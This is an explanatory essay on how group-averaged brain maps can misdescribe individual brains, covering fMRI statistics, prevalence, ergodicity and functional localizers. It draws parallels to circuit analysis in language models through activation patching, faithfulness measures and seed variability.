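# From group-average brain maps to individual brains: lessons for interpreting language models

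## How brain scans and language-model circuits are mapped

Neuroscientists scan people's brains to find out which regions take part in a mental task such as reading. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks work internally, look for the parts of a language model that produce a given behaviour. Both groups usually present their results as maps, which neuroscientists usually make by averaging over people and interpretability researchers by averaging over prompts. Averaging reduces noise, but the result may not describe any individual person or prompt. For example, if a brain response lies a centimetre further forward in half of the people than in the other half, the average shows a weak response spread across both places, a pattern found in nobody's brain.

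In *Parallel Interdigitated Distributed Networks within the Individual Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity*, Braga and Buckner (2017) scanned four people 24 times each. They found that the "default network", which researchers had treated as one system, consists of two networks with neighbouring regions. Averaging scans across people hides this separation.

### What fMRI measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer neural activity. Lindquist (2008), in *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data*, explains that active neurons need energy, so blood flow to that part of the brain increases. The blood brings more oxygen than the tissue uses, which lowers the concentration of deoxygenated haemoglobin. Because deoxygenated haemoglobin weakens the scanner's signal, the signal rises. Neural activity unfolds over tens of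 milliseconds, but the signal starts to rise about two seconds after the activity begins and peaks five to eight seconds after the activity peaks. Soares, Magalhães and colleagues (2016), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, call the signal an indirect measure because it mixes changes in blood flow, blood volume and oxygenation.

The scanner gives one value for each voxel, a small box of brain tissue. In 2008 a typical voxel measured 3 × 3 × 5 millimetres, and a full image of 64 × 64 × 30 voxels took about two seconds. An experiment collected between 100 and 2,000 images per person, so every voxel had a time series.

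The raw level of the signal means little, so researchers compare conditions. Take a person who reads sentences in some periods and nonwords in others. For each condition the analyst combines the timing of the stimuli with a standard curve of the blood response, which yields a predicted time course, x₁ for sentences and x₂ for nonwords. The analyst then fits this equation at each voxel:

y(t) = β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + ε(t)

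Here y is the measured signal, β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of the responses to sentences and nonwords, and ε is noise. (Real analyses add terms for scanner drift and head movement.) Calculating the contrast, β₁ − β₂, at every voxel gives a map of where one person's brain responds more to sentences than to nonwords.

### From one brain to a group map

A single person's map from a short scan is noisy. Dubois and Adolphs (2016), in *Building a science of individual differences from fMRI*, note that since the early 1990s researchers have typically averaged over people to improve the signal-to-noise ratio. Averaging requires a rule for matching voxels in one brain to voxels in another, and the usual rule is anatomical. Software warps each person's brain image to fit a template brain, commonly the Talairach or the MNI (Montreal Neurological Institute) template, so that studies can report locations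 in the same coordinates. But the warping matches shape, and Dubois and Adolphs point out that even the better methods, which align the folds of the cortex, do not guarantee that voxels with the same function end up in the same place.

Most laboratories also smooth the data by replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weighting is bell-shaped and typically 4 to 12 millimetres wide at half its height. According to Lindquist, smoothing blurs the anatomical differences that remain after warping, reduces random noise within large regions, and satisfies an assumption of the statistics that follow. After smoothing, however, activation in a small structure may show up in the wrong place or not at all.

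The group test then runs separately at each voxel. It treats person j's contrast value as

βⱼ = β_group + εⱼ

where β_group is the population average and εⱼ is that person's departure from it. The test asks whether β_group differs from zero. In the simplest case the analyst divides the mean contrast by its standard error, which is the standard deviation over people divided by the square root of their number. With up to 100,000 voxels, and so up to 100,000 tests, some would pass by chance, and analysts raise the threshold to compensate. Whatever is particular to one person's brain sits in εⱼ, which the model counts as random variation.

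### Networks at rest

Many maps of brain organisation come from scans in which people lie in the scanner for five minutes or more without doing a task. Researchers measure how closely slow fluctuations in different parts of the brain rise and fall together. They call this correlation functional connectivity.

Bharat Biswal and colleagues reported the first such result in 1995. According to *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics*, they took 512 images at intervals of 250 milliseconds, picked one voxel that an earlier finger-tapping study had linked to movement, and correlated its fluctuations below 0.1 hertz with those elsewhere in the brain. The fluctuations in other regions involved in movement were correlated with those in the chosen voxel. *Brain network mapping and glioma pathophysiology* recounts that many colleagues suspected an artefact until Biswal ruled out blood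 vessels, head motion and breathing as the main cause. Imaging researchers call the starting voxel a "seed", which is unrelated to the random seeds of machine learning.

Researchers group regions whose signals correlate into networks. *Advances in Human Neuroconnectivity Research* lists the default mode, fronto-parietal, dorsal attention and ventral attention networks as examples. *A spectrum of routing strategies for brain networks* describes a well-known group-level map by Yeo and colleagues (2011), who used a clustering algorithm on data from 1,000 people to divide the cortex into seven networks. The correlations depend somewhat on what people are doing. Dubois and Adolphs report that connectivity at rest shares only about half its variance with connectivity estimated from task scans.

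### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Much of the basic work on circuits uses GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that is tiny by today's standards. As *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes, each token position in the model has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a code for the token and its position. Every component in the model's 12 layers takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it.

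Each layer contains 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Two of its matrices determine which positions it draws on, and two others determine what it copies. An MLP block is made up of many simple units called neurons and transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. More probable tokens have higher logits.

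Researchers sometimes use units other than neurons. They train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each of a model's hidden vectors as a combination of a few active "features" from a very large set. They hope these features match concepts better than neurons do, but features did no better than neurons on *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025).

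Wang and colleagues introduced a standard test case called indirect object identification. The model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The usual measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name.

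Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and the "name mover" heads near the end of the model then copy the remaining name to the output.

### Activation patching

A component can be active without affecting the answer, so researchers have to intervene on components to find out which ones affect it. Their main tool is activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* as three passes through the model.

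1. The clean run uses the original sentence, and the researcher stores the output of each component.
2. The corrupted run uses a changed sentence. For this task Zhang and Nanda replace the second "John" with "Mary", so that the correct answer becomes "John" and the logit difference turns negative.
3. The patched run uses the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with the value stored from the clean run.

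If the third run moves the logit difference back towards "Mary", the component carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. Zhang and Nanda normalise the effect as

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit difference in that run. A value of 1 means that the patch restored the clean behaviour completely, and 0 means that it did nothing. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest.

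Researchers can also patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and the reverse denoising, and they warn that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If a component needs the right input from both A and B, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not recover it because B is still corrupted. If either input is enough, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, but noising A or B alone has no effect because the other input is still intact, so noising misses both.

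The choice of corrupted sentence matters just as much. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" exposes components that track which name is repeated. Replacing it with a third name, "Alice", removes the repetition and exposes components that depend on a name being repeated. Patching misses components that respond the same way to the original and corrupted sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results do not extend beyond the kinds of prompt tested. The method of corruption can also reverse a finding. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the second name instead of replacing it, one early head appeared to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps.

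### From scores to a circuit

Most recent work patches the connections between components rather than whole components. Each component reads the sum of earlier components' outputs from the residual stream, so researchers can draw the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one that uses its output. Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for each edge, which becomes too slow in large models.

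Attribution scores are a cheap approximation. *Conversations* (2025) gives the formula in one line:

score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient on the corrupted prompt

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by the size of the activation change gives the effect that patching would have if the model responded linearly. This method can score every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) explains. But models do not respond linearly, so a gradient measured at one point can give a poor estimate. The paper therefore proposes EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which also takes gradients at intermediate points between the corrupted and clean states.

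According to *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), researchers usually find a circuit by scoring each edge on each prompt, averaging the scores over the dataset, and keeping the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on held-out prompts. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) instead starts from the full graph and repeatedly removes the edges whose removal has the least effect.

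Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour the circuit preserves. The researcher runs the model while replacing everything outside the circuit, typically with values from the corrupted prompt, and calculates

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m is the average logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit, and "empty" is the model with every component replaced. Suppose the full model scores 3.5 on the Mary and John sentences. With every component replaced, it behaves as if it had received the corrupted sentence and scores −3.5. If the circuit scores 2.1, its faithfulness is (2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 5.6 / 7 = 0.8. Faithfulness exceeds 1 when the circuit scores higher than the full model, and it can also fall below 0.

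Percentages from different papers are not always comparable. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, but they compared the circuit's logit difference with the model's without subtracting an empty baseline. By their method, the invented circuit above would score 2.1 / 3.5, or 60%.

Mueller and colleagues used faithfulness to compare ways of finding circuits. They calculated it at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measured the area between the curve and the ideal value of 1, so lower scores are better. On indirect object identification in the small model Qwen-2.5 0.5B, plain attribution scored 0.15 and a version of EAP-IG scored 0.02, compared with 0.72 for random circuits. In GPT-2 small, the two methods tied at 0.03. Exact patching of each edge scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen. They suspect that the slowness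 of exact patching limited them to too few prompts. They also note that testing edges one at a time may poorly predict what happens when many are missing at once.

High faithfulness does not show that a circuit is complete, either. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A circuit that omits these "backup" heads can still score well, even though the model can use them for the task.

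### Three meanings of "seed"

A seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, and papers on language models use the word for at least three sources of randomness. One is the training seed, which sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Changing it produces a different model from the same training procedure.

A sparse autoencoder has its own random seed, which sets its starting weights. Autoencoders trained on the same language model with different seeds can find different sets of features, and this difference comes from the measuring tool because the model hasn't changed.

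The third kind picks the prompts for an analysis. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five models from Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, using a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in the text. For each model, they ran three independent extractions in each of five conditions, which differed in how common the tokens were. This produced 75 circuits in all. The circuits differed between repeated extractions even when the model, task and type of token stayed the same.

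## What a group-average map does and does not say

Suppose a group-average map of reading shows a bright patch in the left frontal lobe. People use a patch like this to support at least four different claims:

1. The average response at this location, over the whole population, differs from zero.
2. Most people respond at this location.
3. A typical person's map looks like this one.
4. This particular person's map looks like this one.

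The usual group test, called a random-effects test, supports only the claim about the average. The other claims depend on how people differ from the average, which the average alone does not show.

### What a significant mean shows

*Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated people to show how a group average can differ from individual effects. In one simulation, people's true effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A random-effects test on 50 people with 20 trials each correctly detected the average effect (p = 0.008). But in a normal distribution with these values, about 31% of people have a true effect below zero, in the opposite direction to the average.

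In another simulation, the mean effect was 0, the spread was the same and each person completed 500 trials. The group test correctly found no average effect, but 32 of the 50 people showed a significant effect when tested individually, some positive and some negative. Ince and colleagues point out that the standard group model allows for such balanced effects, though they do not suggest that these are common. An average of zero therefore does not rule out effects in individual brains.

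For some measures, the group test supports an even weaker claim. In decoding studies, researchers use a program to predict from brain activity which stimulus a person saw. A person's true decoding accuracy cannot be below chance, so a few people with above-chance accuracy are enough to raise the population mean above chance. A significant result therefore shows only that some people have the effect, as Ince and colleagues note.

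### A shared region that nobody has

Differences in where regions are located also cause problems. In a simple example, five people, numbered k = 1 to 5, each have a strip of cortex with eight positions. Person k has a language region (L) at positions k and k+1, and a region for demanding tasks (D) at positions k+2 and k+3. Each region responds with a strength of 1 to its own task and 0 to the other.

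| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | L | L | D | D | – | – | – | – |
| Person 2 | – | L | L | D | D | – | – | – |
| Person 3 | – | – | L | L | D | D | – | – |
| Person 4 | – | – | – | L | L | D | D | – |
| Person 5 | – | – | – | – | L | L | D | D |
| Average response, language | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average response, demanding task | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

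Nobody has a region that responds to both language and demanding tasks, but the averages at positions 4 and 5 are 0.4 for both, which makes it look as if the tasks share a region there. At position 4, persons 3 and 4 respond only to language, persons 1 and 2 respond only to the demanding task, and person 5 responds to neither. The difference between the two averages is therefore 0, although four of the five people respond to only one of the tasks. The average language region also covers six positions instead of two, and its response is always less than half the true strength.

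Scanning more people can make a region look more convincingly shared even when no one's brain shares it. With five people, the mean of 0.4 at position 4 is only 1.6 times its standard error, which is not significant. With 50 people, ten of each kind, the mean is still 0.4 but is now 5.7 times its standard error, so the responses to both tasks are clearly significant. This result is correct, since the average response to each task is above zero. But "shared region" is a claim about individual brains, and checking it requires counting the people who respond to both tasks at the same position, which in this case is zero. This is one reason some researchers use functional localizers to find each person's regions before combining data across people.

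Group statistics can also miss regions that are active in individual people. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* describes a thought experiment with three people whose active areas only partly overlap. The group analysis keeps little more than the area common to all three and treats the rest as noise.

### Counting people

Researchers can test the claim that most people show a response directly. Ince and colleagues recommend testing each person separately, counting the positive results and correcting the count for false positives. Let α be the false-positive rate of the individual test, usually 0.05. Let γ be the prevalence, meaning the share of the population in whom the experiment would detect a real effect. A randomly chosen person then tests positive with probability

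θ = γ + (1 − γ)α

If k of n people test positive, k/n estimates θ, and solving for γ gives

γ = (k/n − α) / (1 − α)

In an example from Ince and colleagues, 24 out of 30 people show an effect in EEG, a recording of electrical activity from the scalp. The estimated prevalence is (0.8 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.79. Their Bayesian method, which starts by treating every prevalence as equally likely, gives a 96% interval from 0.61 to 0.91. The whole interval is above one half, so the data support the claim that most people show the effect.

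A non-Bayesian version tests the "majority null", the hypothesis that fewer than half of the population would show the effect. With 30 people and α = 0.05, rejecting it requires at least 21 positive results. Five people are far too few to tell a majority from a minority, but even a sample that small can rule out the hypothesis that nobody has the effect. If nobody did, three or more of the five would test positive only about 0.1% of the time.

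A prevalence figure depends on what the individual test counts:

- **Detectable effects.** In the simulation with a mean of 0, the estimated prevalence was 0.62, even though practically every simulated person had some effect. The rest had effects too small to detect in 500 trials. Short scans therefore push prevalence down.
- **Direction.** A two-sided test counts positive and negative effects alike. To show that most people respond more to sentences than to nonwords, a researcher needs a one-sided test.
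- **Location.** In the strip of cortex, the prevalence of a language response is 40% at position 4 and 100% over the strip as a whole.

Searching a wider area or time window is useful when people's responses occur in different places or at different times. Ince and colleagues simulated EEG from 20 people, each with a brief response that peaked somewhere between 100 and 400 milliseconds. The group test found no effect at any time point. Testing each person over the whole period gave an estimated prevalence of 1, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.

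Published studies often leave out such counts. *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* criticizes experimental psychology for this, noting that a sentence such as "participants judged X as morally worse than Y" may rest on group averages alone. For brain maps, *Visualising inter-subject variability in fMRI using threshold-weighted overlap maps* (Seghier and Price, 2016) proposed showing the proportion of people who activate each voxel over a range of thresholds. Among 30 adults doing a matching task, this method showed that many effects appeared in only part of the group.

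### Is there a typical person?

Even when most people show activity at each voxel in a group map, few may show the whole pattern, because the majority can consist of different people at each voxel. For example, if each of ten regions is active in 80% of people, independently of the others, only about 11% of people (0.8¹⁰) have all ten active.

The mean can also fall between two kinds of people. Ince and colleagues simulated one group whose effects all lay near 4 and another in which three quarters of the people had effects near 0 and one quarter near 16. Both means were about 4 and did not differ significantly, even though nobody in the second group had an effect near 4.

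Such subgroups can arise when people do the same task in different ways. In *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function*, Seghier and Price (2018) imagine a person in the scanner who sees the digit 8 and must say the sum of all numbers from 1 to 8. One person might add the numbers one after another, while another calculates 8 × 9 / 2. Both answer 36, but they probably use different brain regions. Similarly, people reading aloud can sound words out or recognise them whole. Seghier and Price report that an earlier analysis sorted people who read the same words into four subgroups with different activation patterns. The subgroups differed in age and reading strategy, although the researchers compared these only after finding the subgroups.

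Seghier and Price argue that researchers should treat variation between people as data rather than noise. They distinguish three sources. Some variation is intrinsic. For example, about 7% of people process language mainly in the right hemisphere. Some is strategic and reflects what a person has learned. The rest depends on context, such as stress or familiarity with the scanner.

The main practical example is brain damage. If a person can read using either of two pathways, losing one may do little harm, but losing both impairs reading. An average over healthy readers can show both pathways as active without showing that either one is enough. Researchers can look for such alternatives by checking which regions vary together across people, since regions in the same pathway should be strongly active in the same people.

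### From the group to one person

Inferring that reading activates a spot in Anna's brain because it does so on average requires three further premises. The people in the study must represent the population Anna belongs to. Her brain must work like everyone else's in the relevant respect, which statisticians call homogeneity. Her responses must also have the same statistical properties over time, which they call stationarity, or a result from one session may not hold in the next. In the strip of cortex, stationarity holds because each person's regions stay in the same place, but homogeneity fails.

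The neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza made a related argument about patients in a 1986 paper subtitled "The case for single-patient studies". He accepted that healthy people share the same basic cognitive system, but argued that a patient's errors also reflect damage whose nature the researcher doesn't know in advance. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have damage to different parts of the system, so their average score may reflect no single kind of damage. To justify averaging their scores, a researcher would first have to show that their damage is equivalent. That requires a full analysis of each patient, after which the average adds little. Caramazza concluded that each patient should serve as a separate test of a theory.

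His argument does not apply directly to healthy volunteers, because he assumed they were homogeneous. But he was concerned with the parts of the cognitive system, not exactly where those parts are in the brain. The five people in the strip have identical parts, and their average would still be misleading.

#### Ergodicity

The psychologist Peter Molenaar gave the general argument a mathematical form. He borrowed the term "ergodic" from physics for processes in which variation among people matches variation within one person over time. This requires homogeneity (the same process applies to everyone) and stationarity (its statistical properties stay constant over time). *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* explains the idea with a spreadsheet that has a row for each person and a column for each occasion. In an ergodic process, statistics calculated down one column equal those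 along one row. If smoking were ergodic and 20% of people smoked, everyone would smoke for 20% of their life.

A relationship between two variables can even reverse between the group and the individual. Across people, faster typists make fewer mistakes because they have more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured how far real data depart from ergodicity. They used six datasets in which people had repeatedly rated their moods or symptoms, or had their heart activity recorded. For nine pairs of variables, they calculated the correlation within each person over time and the correlation across people on each occasion. On average, the two kinds of correlation agreed for four pairs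 and disagreed for five. For example, the correlation between worry and depressed mood averaged 0.71 across people and 0.40 within a person, and the within-person correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.89.

Individuals' correlations were also 2.09 to 4 times as spread out as the group correlations. The ratio is large partly because a correlation calculated over dozens of people changes little from one occasion to the next. Still, sampling error does not explain the differences between individuals. With about 130 ratings per person, sampling error alone would give the correlations between worry and depressed mood a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, but the observed standard deviation was 0.22.

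Fisher and colleagues found better agreement for simple averages, which matched for 14 of 15 variables. But arithmetic nearly guarantees this, because averaging a complete spreadsheet by rows first or by columns first gives the same overall mean, whether or not that mean describes any one person.

They also wrote that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, object that this condition is too strict. If a drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by ten points, the average effect holds for each patient, even though their different starting levels make the process non-ergodic. Only the quantity that the researcher wants to generalise has to be the same across people. In a brain map, the position of a region might meet this condition even if the strength of its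 response does not.

#### Evidence from brain scans

Mattoni, Fisher and colleagues (2025) suggest in their review, *Group-to-individual generalizability and individual-level inferences in cognitive neuroscience*, that most processes studied in brain research don't meet the two conditions. They point out that many theories in the field describe mechanisms inside one person, while most studies compare or average people. They recommend using precision imaging alongside group studies. Precision imaging maps single brains from long or repeated scans and can reveal network features that averages hide.

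How well a group average describes an individual brain depends on the level of detail. *Functional connectivity heterogeneity and consequences for clinical and cognitive prediction* (Mattoni, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared the resting-state connectivity of each of 1,165 children aged 11 or 12 with the group's average, using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of values are identical. For connections between individual regions, the mean correlation was 0.41, and the best-matching child reached only 0.60. When the researchers averaged the connections within and between eight large networks, the mean rose to 0.92. It was only 0.56 when they assigned regions to networks at random, so the high figure did not come from averaging alone.

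The low figure comes from the 10% of connections that varied most among the children, and it rose to 0.57 when the researchers included the most variable half. For the high figure, the researchers used a standard atlas to assign each region to a network. That figure shows that most children have similar connection strengths between these predefined networks, but not that the networks lie in the same places.

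#### When patterns within children run against the group

The largest test so far examined the link between brain activity and behaviour. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) analysed scans of 4,423 children aged 9 or 10. The children pressed a button when they saw an arrow but had to hold back if a stop signal followed, which happened on 60 of 360 trials.

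The researchers first compared children with one another by correlating each child's average reaction time with that child's average brain response to successful stopping. Slower children had more activity in the default mode network. The researchers then compared trials within each child and found that activity in this network was lower on trials with slower responses.

The researchers found similar reversals for the time children needed to stop themselves, which they estimated with a computational model. Children who were slower to stop had less activity in most networks. But on trials when a child was slower than usual to stop, activity was higher in several of the same networks. The researchers compared results between children and within each child for four behavioural measures, using four methods of analysis, and the two sets of results diverged in all 16 cases.

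The group result that reversed was a correlation across children, not an average activation map, so the study does not show that average activation maps show activity in the wrong place. Neuroscience News' *The Myth of the Average Brain* therefore overstates the finding when it says children's dynamics are often "the exact opposite" of group-average patterns.

The patterns within children are also averages. Mistry and colleagues calculated a slope for each child, then divided the mean slope by the standard deviation across children to get an effect size. For stopping time in the anterior salience network, which helps people detect important events, the effect size was about 0.15. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, only about 56% of the children's estimates have the same sign as the average. Measurement noise explains some of this disagreement, but subgroups also really differed.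 The researchers divided the children by whether they expected a stop signal more or less as the run of trials without one grew longer. The effect size was about 0.3 in the 2,487 children who expected it less, and the other 1,936 showed no significant effect. In half of the networks, the two subgroups had opposite effects.

### What averages are good for

Averaging remains the most effective way to detect a weak effect with little data per person. In the first simulation by Ince and colleagues, the average effect was 1 and the noise on each trial had a standard deviation of 10. One person's mean over 20 trials has a standard error of about 2.2, so the effect is too small to distinguish from the noise. The mean of 50 people has a standard error of about 0.42, even including real differences between people. But averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions in different people,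 and it does not realign regions that sit in different places in different brains.

Many questions are about populations, such as whether a drug changes the brain's response on average, or whether children and adults differ as groups. Ince and colleagues agree that the mean is the right quantity to estimate in such cases, and they suggest reporting it together with prevalence and individual effect sizes. The textbook chapter *Brain mapping* adds that a map of one person gives little information about how brains are organised in general. Its result may be peculiar to that person.

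For someone who has never had a scan, the population mean is the best available prediction in the sense that it minimizes expected squared error. At position 4 in the strip of cortex, predicting a language response of 0.4 gives a mean squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for predicting 0 and 0.60 for predicting 1. The prediction of 0.4 is still wrong for all five people, because each has a response of exactly 0 or 1.

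## Finding the same functional region in each person

In the strip of cortex, the averages were misleading because they combined people's responses by position. Researchers can instead combine them by function. They first find the voxels that respond to language in each person, then average those voxels' responses across people, even if their coordinates differ from brain to brain. The short task they use to find the voxels is called a functional localizer.

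*Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) uses primary visual cortex to illustrate the problem. This area lies along the same fold in everyone, but its template coordinates differed across ten brains that anatomists examined after death. Software that aligns the folds improves the match for early visual areas, but it does little better than template coordinates for regions in the temporal lobe that respond most strongly to one category of object, such as faces.

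### From faces to language

Vision researchers adopted localizers early, and by 2006 nearly everyone who studied early visual cortex began by mapping the borders of each volunteer's visual areas. In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues extended the approach to faces by comparing brain responses to faces and common objects. According to *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing*, they found an area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that responded more to faces than to objects. About half of the volunteers had this "fusiform face area" only in the right hemisphere, and the others had it in both.

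Saxe and colleagues defined the face area in two ways, from the group's aligned scans and from each person's own scans, then measured its response in separate data. The group-defined area responded less to faces and more to other things than the individually defined areas did. It includes neighbouring tissue in some people and misses part of the face area in others.

Group analysis nevertheless became far more popular during the 2000s, according to *The early origins and the growing popularity of the individual-subject analytic approach* (Fedorenko, 2021). Template coordinates were convenient because software could align scans automatically and researchers could use published coordinates in meta-analyses. A localizer takes extra scanning time, and there was no standard one for language. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, objects that group analysis reveals little about how the mind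 divides up its work.

Language was a good test of this objection. Some people with brain damage lose a specific language ability and little else, yet imaging studies repeatedly reported that language areas also respond to music, arithmetic and memory tasks. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (*New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, 2010) suspected that averaging across people had blended language regions with their neighbours.

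In one localizer, volunteers read sentences such as "the dog chased the cat all day long" and lists of pronounceable nonwords such as "boker" and "desh". The sentences and nonwords had similar lengths and sound patterns, so comparing brain responses to the two mainly picks out responses to the meaning of words and sentences. Fifteen to twenty minutes of scanning gave a clear map in individual people.

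Language maps were harder to divide into regions than face maps. Researchers usually picked out a face area by eye, using nearby folds as landmarks. Language responses covered large parts of the left temporal and frontal lobes, so it was unclear where one region ended and the next began, or which patch in one brain corresponded to which patch in another.

### The group-constrained procedure

Fedorenko and colleagues solved this problem by using the group only to decide where to look. Their procedure, called group-constrained subject-specific analysis, has four steps:

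1. **Overlap the maps.** The researcher marks the voxels that respond significantly in each person, aligns the brains to a template, and counts how many people respond at each voxel. Among the first 25 volunteers, the highest count at any voxel was 18.
2. **Divide the overlap into search areas.** An algorithm starts from each local peak in the counts and adds neighbouring voxels, highest counts first, until the areas meet. This produced 180 areas, most of them small and specific to a few people. The researchers kept the 16 areas in which at least 20 of the 25 people had a responding voxel.
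3. **Select each person's voxels.** Within each search area, the researcher picks the voxels that respond in that person. In 2010 these were all the voxels above a significance threshold. Later studies usually take the 10% with the strongest response.
4. **Measure the response.** The researcher averages the response over the selected voxels, using data that played no part in selecting them, and then averages over people.

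The 16 candidate regions then had to pass four tests. Each had to respond more to sentences than to nonwords in a held-out run, and more to sentences than to a blank period. The difference between sentences and nonwords also had to appear in 12 new people when they read, and again when they listened. Ten regions passed every test. Fedorenko and colleagues kept three more that narrowly failed one test and dropped the other three.

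*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* uses search areas from an overlap map of 220 people. It leaves out the angular gyrus, one of the original 13 regions, because it responds differently from the others and has weak functional connectivity with them. Search areas can also come from an anatomical atlas. In *The Extended Language Network*, researchers chose the top 10% of voxels in each person and found a language-selective region in 95 of an atlas's 380 areas.

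Taking the top 10% of voxels in a search area gives everyone a region of the same size, even if one person's signal is weaker overall. But this hides real differences in size between people, and it selects voxels even in a search area where nothing responds to language.

### Why selection needs separate data

Suppose a search area contains 1,000 voxels, none of which responds to language, and their measured values are independent noise, normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest 100 values will average about 1.75. A researcher who selected those 100 voxels and reported their mean from the same scan would report a strong response where there is none. In a second scan, with different noise, the same voxels would average about 0.

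The same problem is milder in a region that really responds to language. The data used to select its voxels still exaggerate the response, because some of the selected voxels will have noise that happened to be positive. Saxe and colleagues call it "voxel-sniffing" when researchers search near an expected location for the voxel that best shows an effect, then present that voxel's response as evidence for the effect.

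When researchers study a new task, the localizer scan provides separate data for selecting voxels. To measure the response to the localizer's own conditions, they can rotate which runs they use for selection and which for measurement. In *Subject-specific Functional ROIs Enhance Reliability in Language FMRI*, Kube, Thomas and colleagues (2025) collected four runs per person. They selected voxels from three runs, measured the response in the fourth, and repeated this until each run had been used once for measurement.

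### The strip of cortex again

The procedure recovers the true responses in the strip of cortex, where each person's two-position language region lies one step further along than the previous person's. One person responds to language at position 1, two people at each of positions 2 to 5, one at position 6, and none at positions 7 and 8, so the search area covers positions 1 to 6. Ten percent of six positions is less than one, so here the researcher takes each person's two most responsive positions.

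A first scan identifies each person's own two language positions. In a second scan, these positions respond with a strength of 1 to language and 0 to the demanding task. A fixed group region at positions 2 to 5, where the most people respond to language, would instead average 0.4 for language and 0.25 for the demanding task.

The apparent shared region therefore disappears. The procedure does not guarantee this result, because it selects positions only by their response to language. If those positions had also responded to the demanding task, the second scan would have shown it.

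### How much localizers help

Fedorenko and colleagues compared maps from odd- and even-numbered runs within each search area. Maps of the same person had an average correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.10 for maps of different people. The detailed pattern was therefore repeatable but largely specific to each person. In all 13 regions, the difference in response between sentences and nonwords was larger in voxels selected for each person than in voxels selected from the group map.

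In *Subject-specific functional localizers increase sensitivity and functional resolution of multi-subject analyses*, Nieto-Castañón and Fedorenko (2012) found that localizers usually outperform group analysis in both sensitivity and functional resolution, even with the same total amount of data. Sensitivity is the ability to detect a response that exists, and functional resolution is the ability to tell apart neighbouring regions with different functions.

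The strip of cortex shows how a localizer can be worthwhile even though it uses data that could have gone into the main measurement. Suppose each person's measured response includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the group analysis at position 4, the mean language response is 0.4 and its standard error is about 0.33, which includes the differences between the five people. The mean is only 1.2 times its standard error.

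Now suppose the researcher uses half of the data to find each person's region and locates it correctly in everyone. Only half of the data is left to measure the response, so the noise in each person's response rises to about 0.71. But the mean response is now 1 and its standard error is about 0.32, so the mean is 3.2 times its standard error. The added noise weakens the result less than measuring everyone at position 4, where some people do not respond.

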